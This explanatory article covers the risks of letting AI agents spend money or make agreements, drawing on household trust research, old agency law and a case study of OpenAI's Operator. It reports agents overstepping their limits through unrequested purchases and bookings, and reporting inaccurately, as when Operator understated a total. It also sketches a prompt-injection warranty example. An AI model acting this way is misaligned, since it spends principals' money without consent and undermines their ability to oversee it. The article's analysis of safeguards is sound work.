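# Letting an AI agent spend money or make agreements for you: risks, safeguards and trust

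## What changes when software can spend and agree for you

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that takes actions, such as placing an order, paying a merchant or sending an offer, as well as giving answers. The person it acts for, whose money or promise is at stake, is its principal. Lawyers and economists have long used both terms for people. When someone sells a house, for example, the seller is the principal and the estate agent who negotiates for them is the agent.

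Agents differ in how much they do alone. In *SoK*, a survey of security risks when agents trade and pay, Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026) distinguish four levels. At the first, the software recommends and a person buys. At the second, it carries out kinds of transaction that the person approved beforehand, within strict limits, and the person decides the exceptions. At the third, it transacts broadly under a general policy, and people review its work from time to time. At the fourth, people set goals and constraints but don't look at individual payments.

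Most people still do their own buying. Although 54% of adults have used AI for at least one shopping task, only 23% trust it to handle a transaction (Wahba, 2026, *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test*). The payment processor Stripe recorded $20 million in agent orders between Black Friday and Cyber Monday of 2026 (Landymore, 2026, *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping*). It processed $40 billion in payments of every kind over the same period in 2025, so agents probably accounted for about one dollar in 2,000.

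### One purchase from start to finish

Suppose a person wants a new television and gives an agent up to $600 to spend. The person can keep control of the purchase in two ways. They can require a confirmation step, where the agent must stop and get their approval before it acts. They can also set a permission scope, which limits in advance the amount the agent may spend, the merchant, the purpose and how long the permission lasts. Confirmation only works if the person is there and paying attention. A permission scope doesn't require that, but it covers only what the person thought of beforehand.

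| Step | What happens | Where a confirmation step can sit | What a permission scope can limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | The person asks for a television costing at most $600 | The agent restates the task, with any questions, before it starts | Purpose, amount, expiry date |
| Search | The agent reads shop pages and compares models | Rarely worth having, since no money moves | Which shops and accounts the agent may open |
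| Choice | The agent settles on one model | The person approves the model, or a substitute if it is out of stock | Type of goods, brand, new or used |
| Basket | The agent adds the television, a delivery option and any extras | The person checks the items and the final total | Total including delivery; no subscriptions |
| Payment | The agent submits payment details | The last chance to stop before money moves | Amount, merchant, number of payments |
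| Delivery | The shop ships the set; the agent may track or return it | The person approves a return or a replacement | Delivery address; whether the agent may reorder |

Products differ in which of these controls they use. In mid-2025 a writer for AARP, the American organisation for older people, tested Operator, an early agent from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. AARP's *Are You Ready to Let an AI Agent Shop for You?* describes a grocery run that began with a shopping list and a budget. Operator reported that the supermarket was out of the ice cream on the list and asked the writer to confirm a substitute for one brand of plant-based hot dogs. It also needed the writer's permission to pay, and the writer ended the test at that point.

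*OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’* (Constantin, 2026) describes how OpenAI's current product, ChatGPT Wallet, asks the user to approve each purchase before payment. The user adds a card once, then reviews the items, total and card each time and approves with a check such as Face ID or a fingerprint. The payment network then issues a token, a stand-in for the card with its own number, security code and expiry date, so neither the agent nor the shop sees the real card details. Each approval also creates a record of what the user allowed. OpenAI launched the wallet in November 2026 for American subscribers to its Pro plan. According to *ChatGPT Wallet rolls out to more American Express cardholders* (Apetrei, 2026), OpenAI was extending access by early December to Plus subscribers with American Express cards, still requiring users to check the final cart before every checkout.

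OpenAI expects people eventually to let agents handle purchases entirely, within limits on spending, categories or time periods. People would then rely more on setting those limits in advance and less on confirming each purchase. The signed mandates in Google's payment protocol are based on the same idea.

A person checking the final basket is likely to spot a wrong total or an unwanted extra. They are less likely to spot an earlier mistake, because the screen shows the television the agent picked but not the ones it passed over or the questions it never asked. There may also be no person on the selling side to notice anything odd. *Binding Agent ID* (2025) describes a laptop purchase in which the only human act is the original request. The buyer's agent finds the merchant's agent, and the two verify each other's identities. The merchant's agent checks stock, the buyer's agent pays within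 its authorised limits, and the merchant's agent confirms the order and starts delivery.

### Being able to pay and being allowed to buy

"Authorised" can mean two things, and much of the trouble with agents comes from confusing them. An agent has credential authority if it is technically able and allowed to make payments at all. It has transaction authority if the principal would let it make a particular purchase without asking.

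*Preference Is Not Permission* (Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan, 2026) illustrates the gap with a pair of shoes. An agent has a shopper's payment details and a record of her dislike of stiff, narrow shoes. It finds a discounted sneaker with a wide toe. The card works, so credential authority is not in doubt, but she may still want to hear about the shoes before the agent buys them, even if they suit her taste perfectly. That depends on whether the product page describes the fit accurately, whether she can return the shoes, how the price compares with what she normally pays, and whether a warning that stock is running out is believable.

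Even with a valid card and its owner's permission, an agent may be unable to buy something because the seller can refuse to deal with it. Constantin reports that Amazon stops agents from buying on its platform and that United Airlines has said it will block them from booking tickets. In *Delegation Rights*, Zhang and Xu (2026) ask who ought to have that veto. In their view, the agent has no entitlement of its own and uses privileges the account holder already has, under a permission the holder can limit or withdraw.

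When an agent makes a purchase, it is harder for outsiders to tell whether the customer authorised it. A bank may know what the agent spent but not what the shopper authorised, a problem that bankers discussed at a November conference covered in PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026). A payment can therefore look ordinary to the bank even if the customer would have refused it.

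### Why spending and agreeing raise the stakes

Bad advice about which television to buy does no damage until someone acts on it, and the person reading it can think first. Once an agent can make the purchase itself, the person gets that chance only if someone has built in a pause before payment.

Money spent by an agent may not be recoverable. Some goods are final sale, and some payment systems, such as blockchains, have no simple way to reverse a transfer. Even purchases made with an ordinary card may lack the usual protections. When Amazon tested "Buy for Me", a feature that orders from other retailers' sites, it warned that its own return policies did not apply. ChatGPT Wallet keeps the card's existing protections for eligible disputes, such as a defective item, but a working television that the shopper didn't want would not count as defective. *Can You Get Your Money Back* (Bramwell,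 2026) calls the legal protections murky, and American banks have begun to address the question in their own terms.

When an agent makes an agreement, the other party may already have relied on it by the time the agent's user hears of it. In September 2026, a man used Muse, a personal agent from Meta, to handle a listing on Facebook Marketplace. According to Sood (2026), in *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents*, Muse negotiated with a buyer, agreed a price, gave out the seller's address and arranged a pickup without the seller realising that anyone was coming. Backing out of such an arrangement means disappointing a stranger who knows where you live, whether or not the agreement is legally binding.

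Saved payment details also tend to give an agent access to more money than the task requires. Someone who stores a card with a $5,000 limit so that an agent can buy a $600 television has exposed the other $4,400. A token helps by keeping the card number from the agent and the shop, but hiding the number does not cap spending.

An agent can also repeat a mistake without anyone noticing. A journalist who used Muse to book a two-night hotel stay saw a message that the payment had failed and the card had not been charged, although the charge had gone through. The agent made two bookings for the same stay, and hotel staff had to cancel one to spare the journalist a further $408 plus taxes and fees, according to Le Fil IA's *L'agent Muse de Meta a failli me coûter 414 dollars* (2026), a summary of a report in The Information. A person who double-books a hotel generally notices by the second or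 third attempt, but some newer payment systems involve no one who could notice. Under x402, a protocol that Mao and colleagues describe, a website can respond to a request by requiring payment, and the agent pays and tries again without human approval. A fault in that loop could recur many times before anyone looked at the account.

Finally, sellers have a reason to influence an agent that can spend money, and the techniques they have long used to hurry shoppers appear to work on software too. Shimizu and colleagues tested sixteen models on simulated purchases, including some where the product information didn't address the shopper's main concern. Under the most permissive instructions, adding a low-stock notice to those items raised the models' purchase rate by 12 percentage points overall, and by as much as 40 points for a single model.

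How serious these problems become depends heavily on how the agent is set up. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 695 publicly reported incidents and sorted them into 12 kinds of breakdown between people and agents. What a person could know, see, stop or undo depended on how much the agent did between the points where a human was involved, as well as on the underlying model. All 12 kinds occurred both where users took part in every step and where they did not, so close human involvement does not eliminate any of them. Because incident databases collect what reaches the news, they are good evidence of how failures happen but not of how often.

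### Three kinds of failure

Sometimes the agent acts without permission. In the best-known case, in early 2025, Operator spent $31 on a dozen eggs that its user had not asked it to buy. In 2026, after Operator had been discontinued, Meta employees complained that Muse took actions they had not asked for, including an unauthorised booking, according to PYMNTS's *Meta Staffers Say Muse AI Agent Made Unauthorized Booking* (2026). In the simulated shop of *ShopSimulator* (2026), nearly 80% of the errors that Claude 4 Sonnet, now an old model, made at the "buy now" stage were purchases made without confirming the details or after the shopper had refused.

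An agent can stay within its permission and still buy the wrong thing. It might spend $580 of the $600 at a reputable shop on a television that does not support the format of the family's videos, and a spending limit would not prevent that. Visa (2026) built a benchmark to test for this sort of mistake. In its television scenario, the customer mentions a brand that a relative recommended but leaves out the budget, the video format and the need for gaming features, and the model has to find these out by asking. Across 22 models and 15 shopping tasks, 42.8% of runs failed, and models passed all three attempts at the same task only 34.2% of the time. In 54% of the failed runs, or about 23% of all runs, the model still bought something. Some of those purchases may have suited the customer by luck, since Visa also fails a model that buys without uncovering every requirement.

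In the remaining kind of failure, someone else steers the agent. A dishonest shop might hide text in its product page telling any visiting agent to add a $90 warranty. The AI model receives both the principal's request and the shop's page as text, and it may follow the wrong one. Security researchers call this prompt injection. With a $500 television, the total would be $590, which is still under the $600 limit, so only checking the basket would reveal the warranty.

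Real incidents are not always easy to classify. Meta opened an investigation into the Marketplace case, and it remained unclear whether Muse had overstepped its permissions or relied on an authorisation that the seller had given earlier without understanding how much it allowed.

### What delegation is worth, and what asking costs

Still, an agent can save real effort. For a family holiday, the AARP writer told Operator which airports to use, ruled out indirect flights and no-frills airlines, and asked for dates that did not clash with the children's college calendars, which the agent had to find itself. After several minutes it was ready to book. It did the same for a laptop. Planning a trip around two or three timetables can take much of an evening, and an agent can do it while the user does something else.

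Much of that saving disappears if the agent has to ask about everything. A weekly grocery order may have thirty items, and answering thirty questions about brands and sizes would take about as long as doing the shopping. Yet people are reluctant to give up the final decision. Shimizu and colleagues cite a survey of 25,590 people in which 74% would delegate routine shopping tasks, but only about one in ten would let an agent complete the purchase alone. One reasonable reading is that people want the agent to search and compare, and are happy to answer a single question at the end.

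However, an agent's questions protect people only if people read them. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) ran an experiment with 113 people who had no professional software background. One group wrote standing rules for their agent, marking each kind of action "allow", "ask" or "never", and chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. The agent still took 148 actions that went beyond what users in that group had requested, and in 133 of those cases the user had approved the action when the agent asked.

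## Spending by people who share a household

Most people let somebody else spend their money long before they consider letting software do it. One partner takes the other's card to the supermarket, or a daughter orders school shoes through her mother's shopping account, where the card details are already saved. The owner of the card is the principal, and the person shopping is an agent in the older sense of the word. Few households have a formal step for confirming such purchases, and many of the limits are never stated, but the arrangement usually works, more because of the people involved than because of the card.

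### What people share, and how they supervise it

*She'll just grab any device that's closer* (Matthews, Liao and colleagues, 2016) reports a study of device sharing in American homes in the summer of 2014. Ninety-nine people listed the devices in their household and who used them. Twenty-five of them then kept a diary for 21 days, prompted three times a day to record whether they had seen anyone share a phone, tablet or computer, and 24 of the diarists gave hour-long interviews. The researchers picked diarists who had already reported sharing a device at least once a month, so the diaries are better evidence of how households share devices than of how many do.

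The diarists reported 591 instances, with a median of 14 each. Phones accounted for about 42% of them, slightly more than computers, even though people thought of their phones as personal. Several diarists were surprised, including a father who had not noticed how much his children used their parents' phones until he saw that they were involved every time a prompt arrived. A phone with a saved card and a shopping app can also be used to spend money, though neither he nor the researchers were thinking about payments.

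In the interviews, people told 228 stories about sharing devices and accounts. Nearly half were about borrowing, such as a wife picking up her husband's phone because it is nearer than hers. In another fifth, two or more people used a device or account as their own. These were often entertainment accounts, but some were couples' bank accounts. The rest involved setting up a device for someone, helping with a task, looking at something together, or getting into another person's account by accident, usually because that person had forgotten to log out.

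In the case closest to delegated spending, a woman whom the researchers call Maya set up online banking for her father, who doesn't use a computer, and carries out tasks in it when he asks. She has credential authority over the whole account but transaction authority only for what her father wants done, and only their understanding of each other maintains that limit. In 81% of the stories about setting something up, the helper kept full access afterwards, and owners who knew little about technology often never changed the password.

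People applied controls when they trusted someone less. In 60% of the borrowing stories, the lender left the borrower alone with the device. In the others, the lender typed the password and stayed to watch, which is similar to a confirmation step. One man gave his girlfriend the password to his computer but let visitors use it only while he was around.

*I Might be Using His...But It is Also Mine!* (Song, You and Lee, 2021) examines shared streaming accounts in South Korea, where sharers often live apart. It draws on a survey of 160 users and interviews with 31 people who shared 13 accounts. About two in five sharers in the survey used the account casually, typically with family or close friends while one person paid. Just over half split the cost, sometimes with strangers they had met online.

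A guest on a streaming account can't see the owner's payment details, so the risk is smaller than with a card. Still, the way people divided the bill affected how they behaved. When one person paid, that person set the terms. One owner logged in on an old friend's phone himself instead of giving away the password, in effect setting a permission scope that limited access to that device. He didn't expect the friend to misuse the account, but he wanted to be sure he could always log in.

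People who split the cost of an account felt entitled to more say over it. One member who paid a quarter thought this gave them a quarter of the say, and shared the account with a parent without telling the others. Yet when something went wrong, members turned to the owner. Owners had to remind people to pay and find out who was using too many screens. One owner learned by email that someone had logged in from Mexico and changed the login address. The owner planned to tell the other members but cancelled the subscription instead. Many members did not know that the settings page showed who had been using the account.

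Neither study tracked purchases, so applying their findings to a shared card requires some inference. They suggest that giving someone access is quick and often barely noticed, but that whoever opened the account remains responsible for that access.

### What the trust rests on

The people Matthews and colleagues interviewed based their trust on experience. One woman let her spouse use her phone freely but not her mother, who she knew would read her messages. People did not trust relatives automatically, and a parent could trust one child but not another. They also revised their trust when somebody let them down. One man set a password after his roommates kept putting strange files on his laptop.

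Someone who has watched a partner shop for ten years knows whether they compare prices and whether they can resist a sale. The partner knows which coffee the household drinks, and that the month when the car insurance is due is a bad time to buy a television. "Get something for dinner" is enough instruction for a spouse, who already knows much of the missing detail, but not for a stranger.

People who live together can also easily consult each other before buying something. A person in a shop can send a photograph of two lamps and get an answer before paying. Mistakes come to light quickly too, often while the item can still be returned, and the buyer can usually be persuaded to take it back.

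Partners who share a budget also have a reason to spend carefully even when the other isn't looking, because if one wastes $200, both have $200 less. One owner in the Korean study said he paid for his relatives' streaming because whatever his family saved, he saved too. Strangers who split a bill have much less reason to look after one another's money.

In *Trust in Close Relationships* (1985), the psychologists John Rempel, John Holmes and Mark Zanna distinguish three layers of trust between partners: predictability, dependability and faith. Predictability is the expectation that a partner will keep behaving as before. Dependability is a judgement about the partner's character, formed largely by seeing how the partner acts when something is at risk. Faith is confidence about situations unlike any the couple has faced, and it goes beyond what the partner's past behaviour can prove.

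A husband who has bought much the same groceries every week for years is predictable. If he once told his wife that he had lost $100 on something foolish before she saw it on the statement, she learned something about his dependability. Letting him choose a car alone may still take some faith, because his grocery shopping doesn't show how he would deal with a car dealer. Predictability, dependability and faith all take time to develop, so a newly installed AI agent, like a new flatmate, starts without them.

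Flatmates are a useful comparison because they see each other daily but often lack a shared history and budget. In *Security and Privacy Perspectives of People Living in Shared Home Environments*, Pattnaik, Li and Nurse (2024) surveyed people who lived with others outside their family. Although 85% said they trusted the people they lived with, about half thought that devices in a shared home were less secure than those in a family home. People were more likely to think so if they feared that someone would tamper with their devices while they were out, or if they did not trust their flatmates and visitors. The two results are compatible because a person can trust a flatmate and still worry about the flatmate's friends, whom they did not choose.

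Pattnaik and colleagues also analysed posts on Reddit. One post described a roommate who had moved out on bad terms but still had a legal right to enter the property. The poster wanted him to be able to work a smart light and nothing else, but the system offered no obvious way to limit his access to that. A couple who separate with a joint card face much the same problem, but the stakes are higher because money is involved.

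Philosophers distinguish trusting someone from merely relying on them, most famously in Annette Baier's *Trust and Antitrust* (1986). For Baier, trust means depending on another person's goodwill towards you and accepting that they could harm you if it failed. Immanuel Kant's neighbours could rely on him as a clock because he walked so regularly. If he had slept in one day, Baier writes, they might have been disappointed but not betrayed, because he had not been walking for their benefit. People can also rely on someone's fear or self-interest. Shoppers who no longer trust strangers not to poison the food on the shelves may still rely on the strangers' fear of the security guards.

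The difference matters most when something happens that the instructions don't cover. If a tenant sets up a standing order for the monthly rent and then moves out, the bank will keep paying until someone cancels it. A spouse who noticed the payments would say something. Much of the value of letting a family member spend your money is that they look out for such problems without being asked.

Baier's account of trust has a well-known problem, which the philosopher Richard Holton pointed out in 1994. A confidence trickster also relies on his victims' goodwill, but nobody would say that he trusts them. Trust must therefore involve more than relying on someone's goodwill. Goodwill also doesn't guarantee skill. A devoted husband can buy the wrong television, and his wife may reasonably trust him completely but prefer to choose it herself.

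### What a shop could assume

A shop has to guess whether one partner may spend the other's money, even if the couple have a clear understanding. Before payment cards, this question usually arose when a wife bought goods on credit and her husband refused to pay the shop's bill. Courts in England and the United States then had to decide whether she had been acting as his agent.

If a married couple lived together, courts ordinarily presumed that the wife could "pledge her husband's credit", meaning commit him to pay later, for necessaries. These were goods such as food and clothing that suited the way the couple lived. The presumption did not cover extravagant orders or borrowing money in his name, even to buy things she could have bought on his credit.

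The English appeal judge Lord Justice Bramwell traced this authority to the wife's position in charge of the household rather than to the marriage itself, and Haight (1903) quoted him in the New York judgment *Wanamaker v. Weaver*. A sister or housekeeper who ran the home would have had the same authority. The courts inferred permission from a household routine in which one person regularly ordered and another regularly paid.

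*Debenham v Mellon* (1880) tested how far that inference could go. The wife of a hotel manager in Bradford ordered dresses on credit from Debenham and Freebody, a London draper. The Spectator reported that March that nobody argued the dresses were extravagant or overpriced. But the husband had forbidden his wife to buy anything on his credit, and the shop didn't know this. The Court of Appeal held that he did not have to pay, and in November the House of Lords, then the highest court, agreed.

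The Lord Chancellor, Lord Selborne, held that marriage alone did not make a wife her husband's agent, except in cases of necessity, such as when a husband had deserted his wife without providing for her. He accepted that living together could be evidence of authority, but only prima facie evidence, which counts until someone rebuts it. Mellon rebutted it because he had forbidden the purchases and had given his wife an allowance large enough for clothes. The result might have been different if he had led the shop to believe that she could buy on his account, for instance by paying her earlier bills there.

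An American court soon applied the same rule to a marriage that was breaking down, in the 1882 Illinois case *Compton v. Bates*. The wife had bought goods to use after leaving her family, and the sellers took her word that her husband would pay. The trial judge had not let the husband offer evidence that he bought for cash and that he had forbidden his wife to use his credit. The appeal court ordered a new trial. A seller who had never dealt with the husband couldn't treat the wife's promise as his, whatever the couple's earlier habits had been.

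The Spectator thought the English decision was unfair to shops. A draper couldn't know that a husband had privately forbidden his wife's purchases, and a customer would be insulted if an assistant asked whether her husband allowed her to buy a dress. Dishonest couples could also exploit the rule. The husband would put his ban in writing, the wife would order what she liked, and, as the magazine understood the law, neither would owe anything. The magazine wanted husbands to bear the risk up to a reasonable amount, since a husband who objected could publish a notice in the newspaper.

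Lord Justice Bramwell had already considered that remedy and found it worse, because it would make a man liable against his will unless he publicly announced that his wife was not to be trusted. The government took a similar view in 1888. According to Hansard, the record of debates in Parliament, the Attorney General accepted that traders had lost money through such bans, but repeated the judges' view that binding the husband anyway would do greater harm.

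The New York case offered a more practical compromise. Simon Weaver earned $2,000 a year and gave his wife $1,500 of it in monthly instalments for food and clothes. The couple lived in Rochester, and she bought goods on his credit in Philadelphia. A jury found for Weaver, an intermediate court reversed the verdict, and New York's highest court restored it. Under Haight's rule, a shop where the wife regularly bought on her husband's credit could keep selling to her that way until he told it to stop. At a shop new to her, she should explain her authority, or the shop should ask.

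That seems a sensible place to put the question, because the shop has no record to go on at a first purchase. It doesn't fully answer The Spectator, since a shop that asks awkward questions may lose the customer to one that doesn't. But a shop that offers credit without asking has chosen to take a risk in the hope of a sale, a choice the husband hasn't made. The first half of Haight's rule resembles a modern American one, under which a cardholder who gives someone a debit card is generally liable for what that person spends until the cardholder tells the bank to stop it.

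The old doctrine that a wife could pledge her husband's credit assumed that wives had little money of their own. A legal textbook from Thomson Reuters lists four Australian jurisdictions, including New South Wales, that have abolished this power. Even without it, a seller sees only the outward signs of permission and can't see a limit that two people have agreed at home.

### When closeness is the problem

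People who share a household often trust each other because they are close, but that closeness also makes the trust easy to abuse. In *Privacy threats in intimate relationships*, Levy and Schneier (2020) argue that security designers focus mostly on distant attackers, such as criminals and companies, and overlook partners, parents and friends. A partner can pick up the other's phone and probably knows the answers to their security questions. They may also have the password, which people sometimes share as a sign of trust and sometimes under threat. In one survey that Levy and Schneier cite, 31% of participants admitted to looking through someone else's phone without permission in the past year.

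Sharing a household weakens many of the usual protections for payments. A code texted to the cardholder's phone will stop a thief in another country, but not someone in the same home who knows how to unlock the phone. Levy and Schneier warn that snooping by a partner can be the first step in financial fraud.

Shared accounts also let people monitor each other. Long-term partners often keep track of one another's finances, and in many homes this is innocent; one of them might check the statement and notice that the gym has charged twice. A controlling partner can use the same statement to see where the other person has been, whether they have bought a train ticket, and how much they have saved. The partner who controls the account may also be able to cut off the other's card. Levy and Schneier stress that it is hard for an outsider, or even the couple, to tell care from control. One person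 can have both motives at once, and courts are generally reluctant to intervene in family life.

Sharing does not always show that people trust each other, either. Some of the people Matthews and colleagues interviewed had felt obliged to share more than they wanted to, because refusing might have looked like suspicion. One man, two years into his marriage, said that he and his wife were still working out how to share at all, "let alone worrying about sharing too much". If people in ordinary marriages find it awkward to refuse, someone who is afraid of their partner may be unable to refuse at all, and much of household trust depends on being able to object.

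Children cause trouble more often through misunderstanding than malice. One mother in the American study shared a laptop with her teenage daughter, who could have used the password manager on it to get into her mother's bank account. The mother wasn't worried, and she may well have been right to trust her daughter. But a younger child may not realise that tapping a picture of a treasure chest costs money.

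In 2014 the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, sued Amazon over charges that children had run up on their parents' accounts. Amazon's app store carried children's games in which players could buy virtual items with real money. When Amazon introduced these charges in 2011, it did not ask for a password, so a child could spend on a parent's saved card while playing. The following year it began to require a password for any single charge above $20, but children could still make any number of smaller purchases without one. Later, on some devices, after a parent entered the password for one purchase, further purchases could go through without it for a period.

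A federal judge ruled in 2016 that Amazon had billed parents without their informed consent. Both sides dropped their appeals the next year, which allowed refunds on more than $70 million of charges. The children had credential authority because the tablet was logged in, but no parent had given them transaction authority. Amazon's partial remedies were weak versions of the two standard controls, a permission scope and a confirmation step. The $20 threshold limited each payment but not the total, and the password could cover purchases the parent had never seen.

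Voice assistants let people buy things without picking up a device. In January 2017, news outlets reported that a six-year-old girl in Dallas had talked to her family's Echo, Amazon's smart speaker, about dollhouses and cookies, and that its assistant, Alexa, had ordered a dollhouse for about $170 and four pounds of cookies. When a San Diego television station covered the story, a presenter repeated the gist of her request on air, and viewers complained that their own speakers had tried to order dollhouses.

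The smart speakers accepted an order from any voice in the room, including one on television. A parent who hears a six-year-old ask for a dollhouse knows who is speaking and does not take the request as an instruction to buy one. Owners could turn off voice purchasing or require a spoken code for orders, though children in the household would probably soon overhear the code.

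## An agent on first use: OpenAI's Operator and the unrequested eggs

Geoffrey Fowler, a technology columnist, had been using Operator for about a week when it spent his money without asking. OpenAI had released the agent in January 2025 as a preview for subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. Operator used its own web browser, and Fowler could watch it move the cursor. It had booked him a restaurant table and changed a privacy setting on Facebook, but it had also got a calendar date wrong and failed to negotiate with a live customer service agent. These tasks were his only experience with Operator, and none involved shopping.

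### How a price check became a purchase

*I let ChatGPT’s new ‘agent’ manage my life* (The Washington Post, 2025) begins with Fowler asking Operator to "find the cheapest set of a dozen eggs I can have delivered" and adding his address. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1028* dates Operator's purchase of the eggs to 7 February 2025.

To compare prices, Operator needed access to Fowler's grocery delivery accounts. Whenever it needed a password, it handed him the browser and stopped recording while he typed. This kept the password private but didn't limit what Operator could do once he had logged in. Fowler only wanted a search, but by logging in he had also given Operator access to the credit cards saved in those accounts, which he didn't think of at the time.

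Operator first found a dozen eggs for $5.99 on the site Mercato, which had a $20 minimum order. Fowler said it could add more eggs to check the final price. It switched to Instacart instead, and he walked away from his computer. A few minutes later, his credit card app alerted him that he had just made a purchase on Instacart. The eggs later arrived at his door.

The bill came to $31.43. The eggs cost $13.19, and the rest was $7.99 for delivery, $4 in service fees, a $3 priority fee, a $3 tip and 25 cents for a bag. Choosing Instacart made some sense, because reaching Mercato's minimum would have taken four cartons, or $23.96 before fees. But someone looking for the cheapest eggs probably wouldn't pay extra for priority delivery. Operator did decline an Instacart membership.

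Operator reported the purchase only afterwards, and gave the total as $19.68. Fowler thought Instacart's checkout screen had probably obscured some of the fees. If so, a confirmation step might not have fully protected him, because Operator could have asked him to approve a price that was $11.75 too low. In another test, Operator misread a price when he asked it to find a cheaper internet plan. It reported one for $13 a month, but the page offered a plan for $13 *less* than the $68 he was paying. He caught that mistake by looking at the browser window.

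### The question Operator skipped

The confirmation step should have stopped the purchase. OpenAI required Operator to get the user's approval before any significant or irreversible action, including buying something. The rule also appeared in Operator's system prompt, the standing instructions a company gives a model before the user's request. *ChatGPT Operator system prompt* (Willison, 2025) contains extracts from a copy that a security researcher obtained. The instructions were to ask before submitting a purchase but not before adding items to a cart.

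That rule makes sense for ordinary shopping, since few people want to approve every item added to the basket. For a price check, however, it let Operator go as far as the payment page without asking. The only remaining safeguard against a purchase was a request for Fowler's approval, and whether Operator made that request depended on the model. Neither the shop nor the card company required Fowler's approval before the payment went through.

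Another safeguard, called watch mode, paused Operator on sensitive sites, such as email services and banks, if the user stopped paying attention or left the page. OpenAI evidently hadn't treated a shop with a saved card as sensitive. Fowler had left his computer, so watch mode would probably have stopped the order if it had covered Instacart.

OpenAI already knew that Operator sometimes failed to ask first. Its safety report, the *Operator System Card* (2025), came out 15 days before Operator bought Fowler's eggs. OpenAI first ran the model without safeguards on 100 tasks like those it expected from users, and found 13 errors that caused some nuisance. A user could have reversed eight of them within a few minutes. The other five included an email to the wrong recipient, a medication reminder with the wrong date and a wrong item in a food delivery order. OpenAI estimated that confirmations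 reduced the risk from such mistakes by about 90%.

OpenAI then tested whether the finished model asked for confirmation when it should, using 607 tasks in 20 categories. The model asked 92% of the time on average. Most failures to ask do no harm, because the user usually wants the action anyway. Fowler was unlucky because Operator failed to ask before making a purchase he didn't want.

OpenAI told Fowler that Operator had made a mistake and fallen short of its safeguards. The company said it was examining why the agent "occasionally doesn't send confirmations", and promised stricter requirements and better detection of ambiguous requests.

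Later figures suggest that OpenAI improved the part that matters most for spending. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) covers the agent that combined Operator with a research tool in July 2025, and its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) covers three models released a year later. Both give separate results for financial transactions.

| Product and date | Asked when it should have, across actions in general | Asked before a financial transaction |
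|---|---|---|
| Operator, January 2025 | 92% | No separate figure |
| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | 91% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 models, July 2026 | 93–94% | 98–100% |

The rows are only roughly comparable, since OpenAI may have changed the tests between reports, and it considered the 91% an underestimate. Still, the general figure has barely changed, while in these tests the models now almost always ask before making a payment.

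OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) measures something closer to what happened to Fowler. OpenAI placed models in simulated workplace software with vague instructions and confusing permissions, and counted how often they caused harm, including through unauthorised transactions. GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of the three earlier models, had an unauthorised transaction rate of 38.0% without a written policy on when to ask for confirmation and 7.4% with one. For GPT-6 Astra, the rates were 6.8% and 4.3%. These tests were deliberately difficult, so the rates in ordinary use should be much lower. But the tests show that a model can still spend without permission after OpenAI has trained it to be careful and told it when to ask.

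Astra powers dots, the always-on personal agents that OpenAI launched later that month. For dots, OpenAI adapted a second model to review risky actions and block them if necessary. It tested this reviewer on made-up cases, including some where an agent spent money without enough approval. The reviewer generally did well, but slightly less well when it was unclear whether the user had authorised the action. Fowler's remark that Operator could add eggs to check the price is the sort of instruction that causes this doubt.

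### Instant Checkout and ChatGPT Wallet

OpenAI's next shopping product, Instant Checkout, left the agent much less to do. When it launched on 29 September 2025, ChatGPT suggested products, and the user tapped "Buy" and then confirmed the order, shipping and payment details. It began with single items from American sellers on Etsy, and the seller handled payment, delivery and returns. According to OpenAI's *Buy it in ChatGPT* (2025), each payment token worked only for a specific amount and merchant, so a token for a $5.99 carton at Mercato would not have worked at Instacart.

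Inquisitr's *ChatGPT Wallet lets AI agents shop and pay for Pro users* (2026) reports that OpenAI quickly moved away from Instant Checkout and by March 2026 had introduced a redesigned way to find and compare products. In effect, ChatGPT went back to recommending things for people to buy elsewhere. Melissa Bridgeford, who runs a company that makes shopping agents, thought OpenAI had fumbled its first attempt at commerce. She told a panel in June that the change had led early partners such as Walmart to pull out (Kahn, 2026, *AI shopping agents are coming. No one is ready for them*). She criticized OpenAI's business decisions and didn't mention unwanted purchases.

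ChatGPT Wallet, launched on 13 November 2026, again lets an agent do the shopping. The agent, called a dot, has its own browser and can fill a basket by itself, but it can't pay from the wallet until the user approves with a fingerprint or Face ID. Users must be adults, and Steele (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*, adds that their card must be an American-issued Visa, Mastercard or American Express.

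OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) describes the product as the first wallet for agents to require a security check for every purchase. The check is also better placed than Operator's confirmation step, which depended on the model to ask the user. A dot can't supply its user's fingerprint, so if it fails to ask, the items will probably stay in the basket without being ordered.

This protection presumably covers only payments made through the wallet. If a user logs an agent into a shop that has a card on file, as Fowler did, the agent may be able to pay with that card instead. The user would then be relying, as before, on the model to request confirmation before buying. Users who want the wallet's full benefit should probably remove saved cards from the shops their agent visits.

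Shlomit Wagman, a fellow at the Harvard Kennedy School and founder of the company Integria AI, doubts that approving every purchase has much of a future. In *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, Wagman (2026) argues that an agent which needs approval each time is merely "a faster checkout button". That undersells the search, which is often the tedious part. Someone who has spent an evening comparing flights may be happy to press one button at the end. But Wagman is probably right about the direction, since OpenAI itself expects people to hand over more of the decision over time. That would be reasonable only if they had grounds for trusting an agent that they lacked on the first day.

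### Trust without a history

New colleagues often trust each other a good deal before they have any experience of working together. In *Initial Trust Formation in New Organizational Relationships* (1998), the management researchers Harrison McKnight, Larry Cummings and Norman Chervany argued that people make up for the missing history with whatever else they have.

Some people are more inclined to trust others. People also trust a stranger more if rules, guarantees or contracts seem to protect them, or if the situation looks normal. They judge newcomers by reputation and by the group they appear to belong to. A small effort to test or influence the other person can also give them too much confidence, which the researchers call an illusion of control.

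McKnight and colleagues were writing about people at work, but most of this also fits a new AI agent. A user may know OpenAI's name and have read that the agent asks before buying. The card company usually helps with fraud, and the agent visits familiar shops in an ordinary browser. Watching the cursor for a few minutes may feel like supervision. These are all reasons to try an agent, but only the promise to ask has much to do with how it will behave at a checkout, and in Fowler's case Operator bought without asking.

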